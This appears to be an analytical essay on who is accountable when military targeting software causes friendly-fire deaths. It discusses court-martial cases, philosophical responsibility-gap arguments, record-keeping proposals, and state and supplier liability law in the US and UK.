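In the second case, on 17 April 2002, Major Harry Schmidt dropped a laser-guided bomb on Canadian soldiers at Tarnak Farm, near Kandahar in Afghanistan, killing four and injuring eight. The Canadians were holding a live-fire exercise at night, and Schmidt said he had mistaken their gunfire for a Taliban attack. According to CBS News' *Reprimand, Fine For Fighter Pilot*, he also said his superiors had never told him about the exercise.

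Schmidt and his lead pilot, Major William Umbach, at first faced involuntary manslaughter and other charges that could have put each of them in prison for up to 64 years. The officer who ran the preliminary hearing found enough evidence for a court-martial but recommended internal penalties, according to Fox News (2015). In June 2003 Lieutenant General Bruce Carlson decided not to court-martial either pilot. He reprimanded Umbach for leadership failures, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AF won’t court-martial F-16 pilots*.

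Schmidt refused nonjudicial punishment, so Carlson sent him to court-martial for dereliction alone. Schmidt later withdrew his request for a trial, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Major getting Article 15 for friendly fire incident*. Carlson then found him guilty of dereliction, reprimanded him and took $5,672 of his pay. The U.S. Air Force's *Pilot reprimanded, fined in friendly fire incident* quotes Carlson as writing that Schmidt had "flagrantly disregarded a direct order from the controlling agency". Schmidt's appeal failed in August 2004.

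Thirty people died in the two incidents, and no court-martial convicted anyone. Light penalties may be fair for mistakes made under pressure, and they do not show that commanders were morally blameless. But most of the charges were against people close to the shooting, even though the Black Hawk investigators had traced the first failure to the task force. If software accepts a friendly loss, the person who set the casualty weight may be much further from the shooting than any of these officers were.

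The two cases also suggest that punishment depends largely on whether someone broke a rule. Carlson punished Schmidt for disregarding an order, while May's charges fell because he had followed procedure. Both losses were mistakes, and investigators could point to a missed warning or a poor identification. When a system accepts a loss that its settings allow, everyone involved may have followed procedure. Directive 3000.09 sets no maximum risk to friendly troops, so a prosecutor would have to show that the commander had neglected some other order or duty.

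### A risk the commander cannot see

The main objection to holding the commander responsible is that nobody can knowingly accept a hidden risk. An officer who initials a danger-close strike knows that friendly troops are within a set distance of the target. An officer using an integrated targeting system might see only "rockets" at the top of a list. Unless the display also showed the 0.40 expected friendly casualties, an officer who approved the rockets would not be knowingly accepting that risk.

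Showing the commander the casualty weight would help only a little. In the launcher example, doubling the target's value raised expected casualties from 0.05 to 0.45, even though the weight stayed at 100, because the software then fired the rockets as well as the drone. The commander needs to see the expected casualties for the recommended plan and for the alternatives. If a commander saw that the drone would endanger far fewer soldiers and still chose the rockets, it would be fair to say that the commander had accepted the extra risk.

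Defenders of the commander's responsibility can reply that deploying a system one does not understand is itself a fault. A drunk driver is to blame for a crash even if he was too drunk by then to avoid it, because he should not have driven. Heller similarly argues that an operator who keeps using an autonomous weapon after it has behaved unpredictably can hardly plead ignorance. Military law could enforce this. If commanders were ordered to learn a system's casualty settings before using it, a commander who ignored the order would be derelict even if nobody died.

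This reply is convincing when the same person chose the system, had time to study it and could have refused it. A battery commander may have had none of those options. Officials in Washington may have bought the system and set its weights, and the supplier may not let users inspect them. Hegseth's AI strategy memo treats slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", so it gives little support to an officer who wants to wait. In that case, the blame belongs with whoever approved the system or withheld the information.

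Even a diligent commander's knowledge can go out of date. The spread of artillery shells stays fairly stable between tests, so the infantry captain can rely on a published figure. An assignment algorithm's risk to friendly troops can change with every new target value, sensor or software update. A commander might study test results in March and unknowingly run a far more dangerous configuration in June. It would be reasonable to blame a commander who ignored a notice of the update, but not one who never received a notice.

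The reply fails completely when using the system was right despite the uncertainty. Suppose missiles are heading for a crowded ship, and the only defence fast enough is a system whose settings the captain has had no chance to examine. Hundreds of people would probably die without it, so the captain switches it on, and an interceptor kills a friendly pilot. If the officials who fielded the system had tested it as well as the war allowed, neither they nor the captain did anything wrong, although they all contributed to the pilot's death.

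## The view that no one can fairly be blamed

If the captain and the officials all acted properly, the dead pilot's family may find no one who answers for the death. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning that someone should answer for a harm but it would be unfair to hold any particular person responsible. Andreas Matthias of the University of Kassel coined the term while writing mostly about civilian machines, such as lifts and robot pets.

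*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) bases the argument on control. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and were free to choose among alternatives. For an ordinary machine, the operating instructions show who had that control. The person who lights a candle is responsible if it burns down a house in normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because nobody expects a candle to do that.

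Machines that keep learning after delivery do not fit this division. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, at great cost to the business. No operator told the lift to do this. The manufacturer could not have predicted it, because the system had changed its own settings since installation. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face harms for which no one is responsible in the traditional sense.

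### Programmer, commander and machine

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the problem to war by asking whom a court should try if an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence bombed enemy soldiers who had laid down their weapons. In his example, the aircraft correctly detects the surrender and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. The victims are enemies and the bombing would be a war crime, but the case resembles an accepted friendly-fire loss in one respect, because the deaths follow from a calculation that worked as intended.

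The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but they may not have been. If they warned the buyer that the weapon might attack the wrong people, whoever deployed it anyway took on that risk. A machine that learns from experience can also make choices that its programmers did not predict or encourage. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

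Sparrow accepts that a commanding officer can be held responsible for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, as with artillery. But if a machine really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it. The officer would then be blamed for a decision he or she did not control.

Sparrow thinks the machine can't fairly be blamed either, because blame makes sense only where punishment does, and punishment requires something that can suffer. For it to count as punishment, people who later found the machine innocent would have to feel they had seriously wronged it. Dismantling a drone might satisfy a wish for revenge, but few people would feel they owed it an apology. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for adults to control everything they do but understand too little to bear the guilt.

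Sparrow concludes that using these weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He has enemies and civilians in mind, but the family of a pilot killed by his own side has at least as good a claim to an explanation.

The argument depends on the machine having something like goals of its own, which a weapon-assignment algorithm lacks. The algorithm searches for the highest score under a formula that people wrote, using numbers that people or their software supplied. That makes it much closer to the artillery than to the child soldier. Sparrow himself says that the autonomous weapons of 2007 raised no new problem of this kind. His argument applies to present-day systems mainly through a case he mentions in passing, in which a pilot relies on software to label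 radar contacts as friend or foe. If the label is wrong, the pilot's decision rests on an earlier decision that perhaps no person made.

### Criminal guilt and many hands

Courts face a similar difficulty, because most crimes require intent, knowledge or recklessness. War crimes in the conduct of hostilities require direct intent, according to the international lawyer Marta Bo. An engineer whose recognition model mistakes a bus for a troop carrier has no such intent. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that software has no legal personality or intent, so a court cannot convict it either.

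Prosecutors must also link the accused's act to the death, although the developer may have written the code years before the strike. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, expects this link to depend on what the developer or user could foresee. If nobody can explain how the software reached its output, a court may be unable to decide whether the link exists. When Bo wrote, no prosecutor had brought a war crimes case over an AI-enabled targeting system. Military offences such as dereliction require only negligence, but prosecutors must still identify an individual who neglected a specific duty.

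It is hard to blame anyone fairly when a death results from many small contributions, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. Suppose an analyst labels training images that include few head-on views of friendly fighters. An engineer uses them to train a model that meets the accuracy the contract requires. A staff officer sets the firing threshold at 95 per cent, and a captain approves a shot at an aircraft that the software rates 96 per cent likely to be hostile. The aircraft is a friendly fighter, and the pilot dies. With better images or a threshold of 97 per cent, the pilot would have lived, yet each of the four did work that a reasonable supervisor would have approved.

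The problem is older than AI. Bo quotes the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan on ordinary air strikes, after which the commander can blame faulty intelligence and the specialist who estimated the casualties can blame pressure from the commander. Software adds more people and steps. Holland Michel (2024), in *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies*, describes how a false detection can lead planners to overvalue a target and then attack it, which may result in friendly fire. He argues that if the people earlier in the chain could not have detected the error, and so could not be held responsible, the person who makes the final decision could not be held responsible either.

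One apparent remedy is to let a single person decide everything. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) cites a theorem by Braham and van Hees about groups that judge options on several criteria, as a hiring panel does. Such a group can avoid both responsibility gaps and fragmentation, which roughly means that different members answer for different parts of the outcome, only if one member dictates the decision. The theorem does not apply directly to a targeting chain, which differs from a hiring panel, but it suggests that an army that wants one fully responsible officer must give that officer real power over the whole decision, which few people in a large network have.

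### Bo's reply to Heller

Heller argued that human soldiers also make honest mistakes for which no one is guilty, so the gap matters only if machines make it larger. Bo replies that human and machine errors cannot be cleanly separated for this comparison, because armed forces usually combine soldiers and machines rather than choosing between them. Bo cites British and American policy documents that treat such teams as the normal way to use military AI. People contribute to the machine's errors when they label its data and choose its assumptions, and the machine contributes to theirs when it selects what they look at.

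Suppose a captain approves a shot because the shared map shows a friendly fighter as a missile. The captain made an error, but almost anyone with that map would have made it. Bo borrows the term "forced error" for a human mistake that earlier faults in the system made inevitable. Such a mistake would fit neither category in a tally that separates human errors from machine errors.

There are also few figures to compare. Bo notes the lack of statistics on how often people pick wrong targets, and doubts that an accuracy rate from one set of test data will hold in a new conflict. The objection is sound, but the lack of figures that prevents Heller from showing that machines will shrink the gap also prevents critics of autonomous weapons from showing that mixed teams have enlarged it.

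Bo also rejects the idea that some gap in responsibility is a fact of war. She agrees that courts rarely punish unlawful attacks, but traces this to causes that people could change. The law focuses mainly on intended harm, governments have little will to pursue cases of unintended harm, and many officials assume that some mistakes are unavoidable. Calling a death a "mistake" can hide a recurring fault. Bo expects courts to pay more attention to failures of supervision and to risks that the accused could have understood. She asks when programmers, or the officials who review new weapons, should face charges.

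A test of foreseeable risk would do little to close the gap for errors that nobody could foresee. It suits accepted losses much better, because the software calculated the risk before the shot, and anyone who saw "0.40 expected casualties" on a screen can hardly call the casualty unforeseeable. However, Bo is writing about war crimes against civilians, so for most friendly deaths the reform would have to come in military law.

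### Blame for the nearest person

Someone may be blamed even if nobody deserves it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) defines this as the person nearest the system, who absorbs the blame for failures that a much wider arrangement produced. Bo quotes Elish's work on aviation, which found that responsibility stayed with the pilot as automated systems took over more control of the flight. Holland Michel sees the same pattern in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, after which some people blamed humans for responding badly to technical failures that no one had anticipated.

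In the example of many hands, the captain is the most likely to be blamed. The captain's name is on the approval, which came seconds before the pilot died, whereas the analyst finished labelling images years earlier and may not know about the shot. If investigators look no further than the captain, the images and the threshold will stay the same, and the next captain will face the same risk.

Elish's worry therefore counts against any rule whose only merit is that there is always someone to blame. Sparrow likewise thought that armies could insist on holding the commander responsible for whatever an autonomous weapon does, but only by risking "a grave injustice" to their own officers.

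### Tolerable harm and responsibility accepted in advance

Some philosophers deny that such a gap in responsibility should rule out a weapon. In *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) hold that Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, and the adults who helped him are clearly responsible for killings by the children the group abducted and armed in central Africa. They argue that it is negligent to give a dangerous task to a person or machine that is not competent to do it, and that the blame will usually reach senior officers and politicians.

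They compare a competent automated weapon to a bridge. Engineers build a bridge to a tolerance level, a required standard of reliability set by weighing the cost of building against the harm of a collapse and considering who would suffer it. If a 7-ton lorry brings down a bridge with a posted limit of 5 tons, the driver is responsible. If the bridge collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if it falls in a once-in-300-years flood, the deaths may be nobody's fault, since the money for a stronger bridge could have done more good elsewhere.

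For some products, a single bad result cannot show whether the standard has been met. Simpson and Müller give the example of an anti-malaria drug that should cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000. The same is true of friendly losses. If each drone strike is expected to cause 0.05 friendly casualties, 200 strikes should cause about ten. Any one death is consistent with that estimate, but thirty deaths across the 200 strikes would strongly suggest that it was wrong. A force that investigates each death separately and never adds them up could miss the error.

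Simpson and Müller ask whether someone set a fair level of risk, rather than who is to blame for a death. Fairness depends partly on who benefits. When the launcher in the earlier example begins to threaten a headquarters, a strike protects the staff there, while the squad beside the launcher bears the extra danger. They argue that public authorities have a duty to regulate such risks. The United States has largely not met that duty for friendly troops, since Directive 3000.09 sets no maximum risk. An officer who accepts 0.45 expected casualties therefore cannot cite a published standard the way a bridge builder can.

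Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose filling the gap with "blank check" responsibility, under which a person of high enough standing agrees beforehand to take responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already provides a way to share responsibility for such weapons.

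A general who promises in advance to take responsibility for the system has at least consented, unlike a captain who was issued with it. It would be fair to expect the general to explain a death to the family, or to resign over it. But that consent would not justify prison, because it does not make the general guilty of a choice that someone else made months later without the general's knowledge. The promise also protects nobody unless it gives the general a reason to ask how the system works before making it.

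### Where the casualty weight came from

Matthias describes one case that resembles an accepted loss. A program examines cells for lung cancer in places that have no specialist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant accepting more false alarms. Matthias says that the programmer cannot justly be held responsible for those alarms if everyone knew the program's limits. This conclusion is too strong, because the programmer chose which patients would bear the errors. He may deserve no blame for that choice, since a missed cancer is worse than a false alarm, but a healthy patient diagnosed with cancer can reasonably ask him to justify it.

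The same is true of a casualty weight that a person typed in. In the launcher example, an officer who lowers the weight from 100 to 50, knowing that the software will then add the rockets to the drone, has decided that the army will accept more friendly casualties for the same gain. The officer does not know which soldiers will die, but neither does a commander who orders an assault. The responsibility gap is narrow here, and what remains in dispute is whether 50 was defensible.

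Blame is even harder to assign if the software learned from past decisions how much weight to give a friendly casualty. Commanders who fired both weapons at the launcher would have acted as if a casualty counted for less than 90 points. Software trained to imitate them will do the same, although none of them ever stated such a figure. Some of them may not have known that friendly troops were nearby. Their strikes would then have been mistakes, but software trained on the records could treat them as examples to follow and accept such losses as a matter of policy.

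Such a weight may not exist as a number that someone can read. Matthias contrasts older expert systems, whose written rules an engineer can inspect and correct, with neural networks, whose knowledge people can infer only by testing. Engineers could estimate the weight by showing the software invented cases and raising the expected casualties until it stopped recommending the rockets. If it changed its recommendation at 0.60 casualties for a gain of 36 points, it was treating a casualty as worth about 60 points. But it might treat casualties differently for other targets, and the estimate could go out of date if the system continued to learn.

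A default value is easier to find but no easier to blame on anyone. Suppose the supplier delivers the software with a placeholder weight of 50. The supplier expects the army to replace it, while the army assumes the supplier tested it. Both are wrong, and the software fires the rockets. Nobody chose the trade-off, but someone should have been assigned to check it, and whoever failed to assign them is at fault.

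The weight's effect can also change while the weight itself stays the same, as it did when an officer doubled the launcher's value and the software added the rockets. If a different officer had set the weight, that officer never agreed to 0.45 expected casualties, and the officer who raised the launcher's value was thinking about a headquarters. Each number can be reasonable by itself, but neither officer decided how many launchers a soldier's life is worth.

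Unlike the behaviour of Matthias's lift, the outcome in these cases was predictable apart from the learned weight. Anyone with the formula could have worked out in a few minutes that doubling the value would add the rockets. The responsibility gap exists because the organisation asked nobody to do this calculation, and it can close most of the gap by assigning someone to do it.

### Making the choice traceable

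Several proposals would require someone to do that calculation, or at least require a record of who did not. How much they can achieve depends on the kind of responsibility gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four kinds, which *Crisis Governance at the Joints* sets out in a table. Nobody may be to blame for a harm, nobody may be able to explain the decision, no public body may explain it to citizens, or nobody may be aware and able enough to prevent the harm. People can use good records to explain a decision even when nobody is to blame for the harm.

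Suppose that both weapons fired after the launcher's value had doubled, and that a soldier in the nearby squad died.

The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025) require an identifiable official, the Accountable Officer, for each AI-enabled function. This officer must document and accept the technology's risks and limitations, and remains accountable after delegating a task. When the system moves from purchase into service, a written record must show who takes over. Other officials still answer for their own contributions.

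In the launcher case, this rule would give investigators the name of the official in charge of the targeting system, but not necessarily the names of the two officers who set the numbers. That would require an owner for each weight, limit and target value. Even then, investigators would find that each officer had chosen a sensible number. Someone must also be responsible for the ratio between the two numbers and recalculate the expected casualties whenever either one changes.

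An officer who is responsible for the casualty weight and fears punishment for friendly deaths may set it so high that the software never fires near friendly troops. In the original example, any weight above 1,200 has this effect. The launcher would survive and might kill more soldiers elsewhere, and nobody would trace those deaths to the weight. The responsible officer also needs the authority to change the weight and the time to test it. Without them, a junior officer given the job would take the blame for a number they couldn't control.

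In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose that planners add machine-readable rules to an ordinary military order. Before a mission, the officer who approves the plan is recorded as having set its scope. The machine then checks each act against the rules before carrying it out, even if it has lost contact with its base. Their example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone, and they leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

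If the commander had signed a plan with a limit of 0.10 expected friendly casualties, the software would have had to reject the rockets or ask for new approval once the launcher's value rose. The record would show that the commander had agreed to a strike with 0.05 expected casualties but never to one with 0.45. If the plan contained only the casualty weight, the signature would be much weaker evidence of what the commander had agreed to, because the weight stayed at 100 throughout. Holland Michel recommends asking beforehand who would be responsible for each way a system or its user might fail. To cover accepted losses, planners would also have to ask who would be responsible when everything works.

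**Logs of rejected options.** Blycha and colleagues would log each verdict and approval against a named officer, partly so that an inquiry into fratricide, the killing of one's own side, could find out who authorised the attack and on what data. Their defence proposals do not include the plans that an optimiser considered and rejected, and the record-keeping duty in the Senate committee's draft may not cover them either. In the launcher case, those plans are the most informative part of the record:

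| Plan | Expected own casualties | Score with launcher worth 100 | Score with launcher worth 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets and drone | 0.45 | 51 | **147** |
| Rockets alone | 0.40 | 50 | 140 |
| Drone alone | 0.05 | **55** | 115 |
| Hold fire | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An investigator could see at once that a much safer plan was available and that the system passed it over because the launcher's value had changed. If the log held only the chosen plan, the investigator would learn that rockets and a drone had scored 147, but not what the army gave up by choosing them. The log should also record how many of these rows the approving officer saw, because an officer who was not shown a risk did not knowingly accept it.

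Records are of little use unless people independent of the decisions they describe can examine them. Critics saw this weakness in the Israeli army's inquiry into Be'eri. The Australian policy requires reviews after incidents, and parliamentary committees and the national auditor can examine the defence department from outside. Holland Michel argues that accountability procedures hidden from the public are unlikely to work for long, although an armed force has good reason to keep its exact thresholds secret from an enemy.

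Outside investigators with access to the software could rerun the strike with the same sensor data, but with the launcher's value restored to 100, and see whether the software now chose the drone alone. If it did, this would show that the change in value caused the recommendation, provided that the force had saved the data and the exact version of the software. This test works well for a fixed formula. For swarms of cooperating drones, *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) warns that the machines' "reasoning" may be so alien to people that it complicates any later review.

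Even all four measures together would leave some questions unanswered. In the example, the rockets account for an estimated 0.40 of the 0.45 expected casualties, so the chance that they killed the soldier is about eight in nine, and the chance that the drone did is about one in nine. Unless physical evidence settles the matter, the family cannot learn from the logs whether the safer plan would have saved him. The logs also cannot establish how many people at the headquarters would have died if the launcher had survived. A signature proves that an officer approved a number, but the officer may not have understood it. No record can show that 100 points was the right weight for a soldier's life.

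## The view that the state or the supplier should be liable

A soldier's family may have a fair claim to compensation even if no officer deserves blame. Civil liability suits such cases, because a state or a company can owe money although nobody has committed a crime. In the launcher example, two officers each chose a sensible number, and the system, using both numbers, sent rockets towards a squad. No court would convict either officer, but both worked for the same army, and the state behind it bought the software, put it into service and can afford to pay. The state also benefits from destroying the launcher, while one family bears the loss alone unless the state shares it.

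The supplier may also have contributed to the loss, through the images it used to train the software or a setting it left at its default value. Holding the state or the supplier liable looks more promising than searching for a guilty individual, but in practice the law protects both from most friendly-fire claims.

### What a state owes under international law

Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that military AI raises no special problem for state responsibility. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state is responsible if an act is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. A commander is an organ of the state, so the commander's acts count as the state's, even if they go against orders. These general rules do not require anyone to have had a guilty mind.

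Pacholska applies them to an imaginary military base guarded by an automated gun. Villagers fleeing an attack approach the base at night, carrying machetes for protection, and do not respond to warnings. If a fully autonomous gun fires on them without further checks, the state is responsible, because the commander's decision to use a weapon that skipped a feasible check is attributed to the state.

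Suppose instead that the commander asks human sentries to look, they wrongly confirm that the group is hostile, and the commander approves the shot. If no other precaution was feasible, Pacholska thinks the state has probably broken no rule, because an honest and reasonable mistake does not breach the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. The modest evidence for this reading includes a 2005 award by the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission and the official positions of Israel, New Zealand and the United States, and some scholars reject the reading. If it is right, a claimant need not prove anyone's guilt but can still lose because the commander's mistake was reasonable. The result is the same whether the sentries or a computer supplied the wrong information, so Pacholska attributes this gap to the law of war and not to AI.

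For future weapons that can rewrite their own rules, she suggests changing the law to treat the weapon as an agent of the state. The state would then be responsible without a finding that the commander did wrong. Such a finding could expose the commander to discipline for a malfunction that nobody could have predicted. This change is not needed for a weapon-assignment algorithm that follows a written formula, because people chose the formula and its numbers.

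The American law professor Rebecca Crootof would go further and make states pay for serious violations of the law of war by their autonomous weapons, whether or not anyone was at fault. *War Torts* (2016) points out that such a weapon could sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, so no one would be guilty of a war crime. Crootof compares autonomous weapons to the machinery of the Industrial Revolution, which injured so many people that courts responded by developing modern tort law, the law of compensation for civil wrongs. In 2022 she extended the proposal to all weapons and to lawful attacks that harm civilians, which would cover the reasonable mistake at Pacholska's base.

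Crootof's scheme is attractive because victims would not have to reconstruct who knew what inside a secret system. But states would have to agree to it, and those with the most advanced weapons would expect to pay the most. Her proposal also concerns harm to civilians, so a state could adopt it in full and still owe nothing under it for a soldier killed by his own side.

### Claims between states

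Under the law of state responsibility, claims are normally brought by one state against another. If an American interceptor killed a British pilot, the pilot's family could not take the United States to the International Court of Justice. Britain would have to bring the claim, and it might prefer not to quarrel with an ally. Britain would also have to identify an obligation that the United States had broken. A friendly-fire death does not in itself breach targeting law, so the claim would probably depend on another obligation, such as a safety rule in an agreement between the two forces. If the pilot was American, no other state could bring a claim.

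A hostile state has less reason than an ally to hold back from legal action. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an F-14 fighter. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending. Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice in 1989. In a 1996 settlement, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranian victims, without admitting legal responsibility.

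Under Article VIII of NATO's 1951 Status of Forces Agreement, each member country waives claims against the others for the injury or death of its service members on duty. The agreement applies mainly on the members' home territory, so allies fighting elsewhere need separate arrangements. A waiver makes sense between armies that expect to do each other roughly equal harm over time, but it leaves injured soldiers dependent on their own country.

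### An American soldier's claim against the government

In the United States, the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the government for the negligence of its employees. But in *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court ruled that the government is not liable under the Act for injuries that arise from military service. Rudolph Feres had died in a barracks fire, and his family said the Army knew, or should have known, that the heating was unsafe. The ruling also covered a case in which an Army surgeon had left a towel in a soldier's abdomen.

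The court reasoned that the Act makes the government liable in the way a private person would be, but no private person commands an army. It added that liability would vary with the law of the state where a soldier was posted, and that Congress had already provided benefits for soldiers' deaths and injuries. Later decisions put more weight on discipline, since a trial might require soldiers to testify against their commanders about the orders they received.

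The rule has many critics. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in 1987 that the court had decided *Feres* wrongly, and in 2019 Congress created a way to claim for malpractice in military hospitals. But overturning *Feres* would not let most friendly-fire victims sue the government, because the Act separately excludes claims that arise from the armed forces' combatant activities in time of war.

The family of a dead American service member receives $100,000 and may be entitled to insurance money and a monthly income. An advantage over a lawsuit is that the family does not have to prove that anybody made a mistake. But the payment is the same whether the Army tested its software carefully or gave friendly casualties a weight of zero, so it gives officials no financial reason to look for a safer setting. No judge orders them to disclose the setting they used, either.

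### The British tank case

British soldiers have more room to sue. The Crown Proceedings Act of 1947 barred most claims for injuries in service until Parliament suspended that bar in 1987. That left combat immunity, a rule made by judges that a soldier owes no duty of care to others while fighting an enemy.

*Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013) tested how far that immunity extends. On 25 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Challenger 2 tank fired on another near Basra, killing Corporal Stephen Allbutt and Trooper David Clarke and injuring two other soldiers. Allbutt's widow and the two injured men sued the ministry, arguing that it should have fitted the tanks with available equipment for identifying targets and tracking friendly positions, and should have trained crews better to recognise vehicles. They did not sue over the decision to fire. The Supreme Court heard their case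 together with claims over soldiers killed in lightly armoured Land Rovers by roadside bombs.

The court refused, by four votes to three, to dismiss the claims without a trial. Lord Hope, writing for the majority, held that combat immunity does not cover every earlier step leading to a battle. Officials who buy equipment and plan training at home can usually weigh the options without being under fire. The majority also warned that courts must not impose duties that are unrealistic or interfere with fighting. The dissenting judges thought that choices about equipment depend on budgets and military policy, which courts are badly placed to review. Since the judges decided only that the claims could proceed, the ruling does not establish that the ministry was negligent.

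The court also held unanimously that soldiers abroad remain under British jurisdiction for the purposes of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life. A human-rights treaty like this is an exception to the pattern of claims between states, because it lets people bring claims against their own government.

Under *Smith*, much would depend on when someone chose the numbers in a targeting system. If officials in London set the casualty weight at 50 when they approved the system a year before the war, their choice resembles the decision not to fit identification equipment, and a court might examine it. If a staff officer doubled the launcher's value while it was threatening a headquarters, that choice is much closer to combat, and immunity would probably cover it. In the launcher example, the two numbers together produced the danger, so a judge would have to consider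 separately two decisions that the software had combined.

Parliament later shortened the time for such claims. Claimants normally have three years to sue for an injury, and judges can extend that, but the Overseas Operations Act of 2021 bars extensions beyond six years for claims from operations abroad. The six years run from the injury or from when the claimant learned the relevant facts. The Act sets a similar limit on human-rights claims. Six years is long enough to sue over missing equipment that any tank crew could point out, but it may be too short if a family first has to find out that a number in classified software played a part.

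### What allied troops can claim

If an American system killed a British soldier, the soldier's family would face obstacles in the courts of both countries. In the United States, the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims arising from combatant activities, whatever the victim's nationality, and claims that arise in a foreign country. British courts would normally refuse to hear a case against the United States over what its forces did in battle, because a state is immune from suit in another state's courts over its military acts.

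The family might do better to sue the British government. If British forces could have fitted their vehicles with a device that the American network recognised but failed to, *Smith* would support a claim even though an American fired the shot. The family would recover only if that failure was negligent and contributed to the death. They could not use the claim to challenge an American casualty weight.

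Unless the state or the supplier is liable, the families of allied victims depend on voluntary payments. After the Black Hawk shootdown of 1994, the United States paid $100,000 to the family of each foreign victim. A government can make these payments quickly and without a trial, but it can also refuse, and it does not have to explain what went wrong. If allied forces were responsible for the American F-15s lost over Kuwait early in the Iran war, Americans seeking compensation would likewise depend on voluntary payments from an allied government.

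### The case for making the supplier pay

A soldier who cannot sue the government may try to sue the company that built the weapon. There are good reasons to allow this, since the supplier chooses the training data, the default settings and many of the tests. A captain with seconds to act cannot fix a recognition model that was trained on too few head-on pictures of friendly fighters, but the supplier can fix it for every unit that uses the software.

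Liability might also reward safer products. Suppose a supplier expects faults in its software to cause ten deaths over the life of a contract, at $5 million in damages for each. It will add about $50 million to its price. A competitor that expects four deaths needs to add only $20 million, so it can charge $30 million less if its other costs are the same. Without liability, the competitor gains nothing from its extra care unless the buyer notices the difference. This incentive depends on the army being able to choose between suppliers, which it often cannot do once a system runs across a whole force.

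American courts have mostly rejected these claims. The leading case is *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine pilot, drowned when his helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia during a training exercise. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward, against the pressure of the water, and a jury awarded him $725,000.

The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a supplier can avoid liability for a design defect if three conditions are met:

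- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The court reasoned that choosing a military design involves "the trade-off between greater safety and greater combat effectiveness". The law protects the government from suits over such choices. If people could sue the supplier instead, the supplier would raise its prices, and the government would end up paying anyway.

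A casualty weight is about as direct an example of that trade-off as one could find. The *Boyle* conditions would probably apply as follows if a soldier near the launcher died because the weight was 50, low enough for the software to add the rockets:

| How the software came to have a weight of 50 | Would *Boyle* protect the supplier? |
|---|---|
| The army ordered 50 after the supplier explained the danger | Yes |
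| The army ordered 100, but the supplier delivered 50 | No, because the product did not conform |
| The contract did not mention a weight, and the supplier left its own placeholder in | Probably not, because the army approved no specification for it |
| The army approved 50, but the supplier hid tests that showed the danger | No, because it gave no warning |

A neural network's learned behaviour fits the conditions less well than a hatch that an official can approve from a drawing, because nobody can specify in advance how the network will respond to every aircraft. A supplier could answer that the army tested the finished model and accepted its error rate. A central dispute in any case about AI is likely to be whether such tests count as approval of a precise specification.

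### Suppliers and combat

Suppliers have had a broader defence when the harm happens in combat rather than in training, where Boyle died. Relatives of some passengers on Flight 655 sued the United States and several companies that helped build the Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court in California dismissed the claims against all of them.

The court held that the exclusion for wartime combat protected the government even though Congress had not declared war. The judges thought Congress did not want the fear of lawsuits to make crews hesitate in battle. They also saw little sense in compensating victims of negligence when so many other innocent victims of war receive nothing. They extended the protection to the companies because a suit against them would impose the same duty of care that Congress had removed.

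A year later, a federal trial court in California applied this reasoning to friendly fire in *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft* (1993). During the Gulf War, an American A-10 aircraft fired a Maverick missile that hit a Marine Corps armoured vehicle, killing seven Marines. Relatives of some of the dead sued Hughes, the missile's maker, alleging that a manufacturing defect had sent it off course. The judge dismissed the case. He relied on *Koohi* and also found that a trial would require the court to review military decisions, since Hughes could argue that the pilot or his orders had caused the deaths. A trial would also require secret information about the missile.

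The argument about hesitation is much weaker for a supplier than for a ship's crew. An engineer who selects training images in an office is not under fire, and soldiers would want extra caution at that stage. Secrecy is a more serious problem. A family could hardly prove that a threshold was too low without seeing it, and an enemy who learned the threshold could exploit it.

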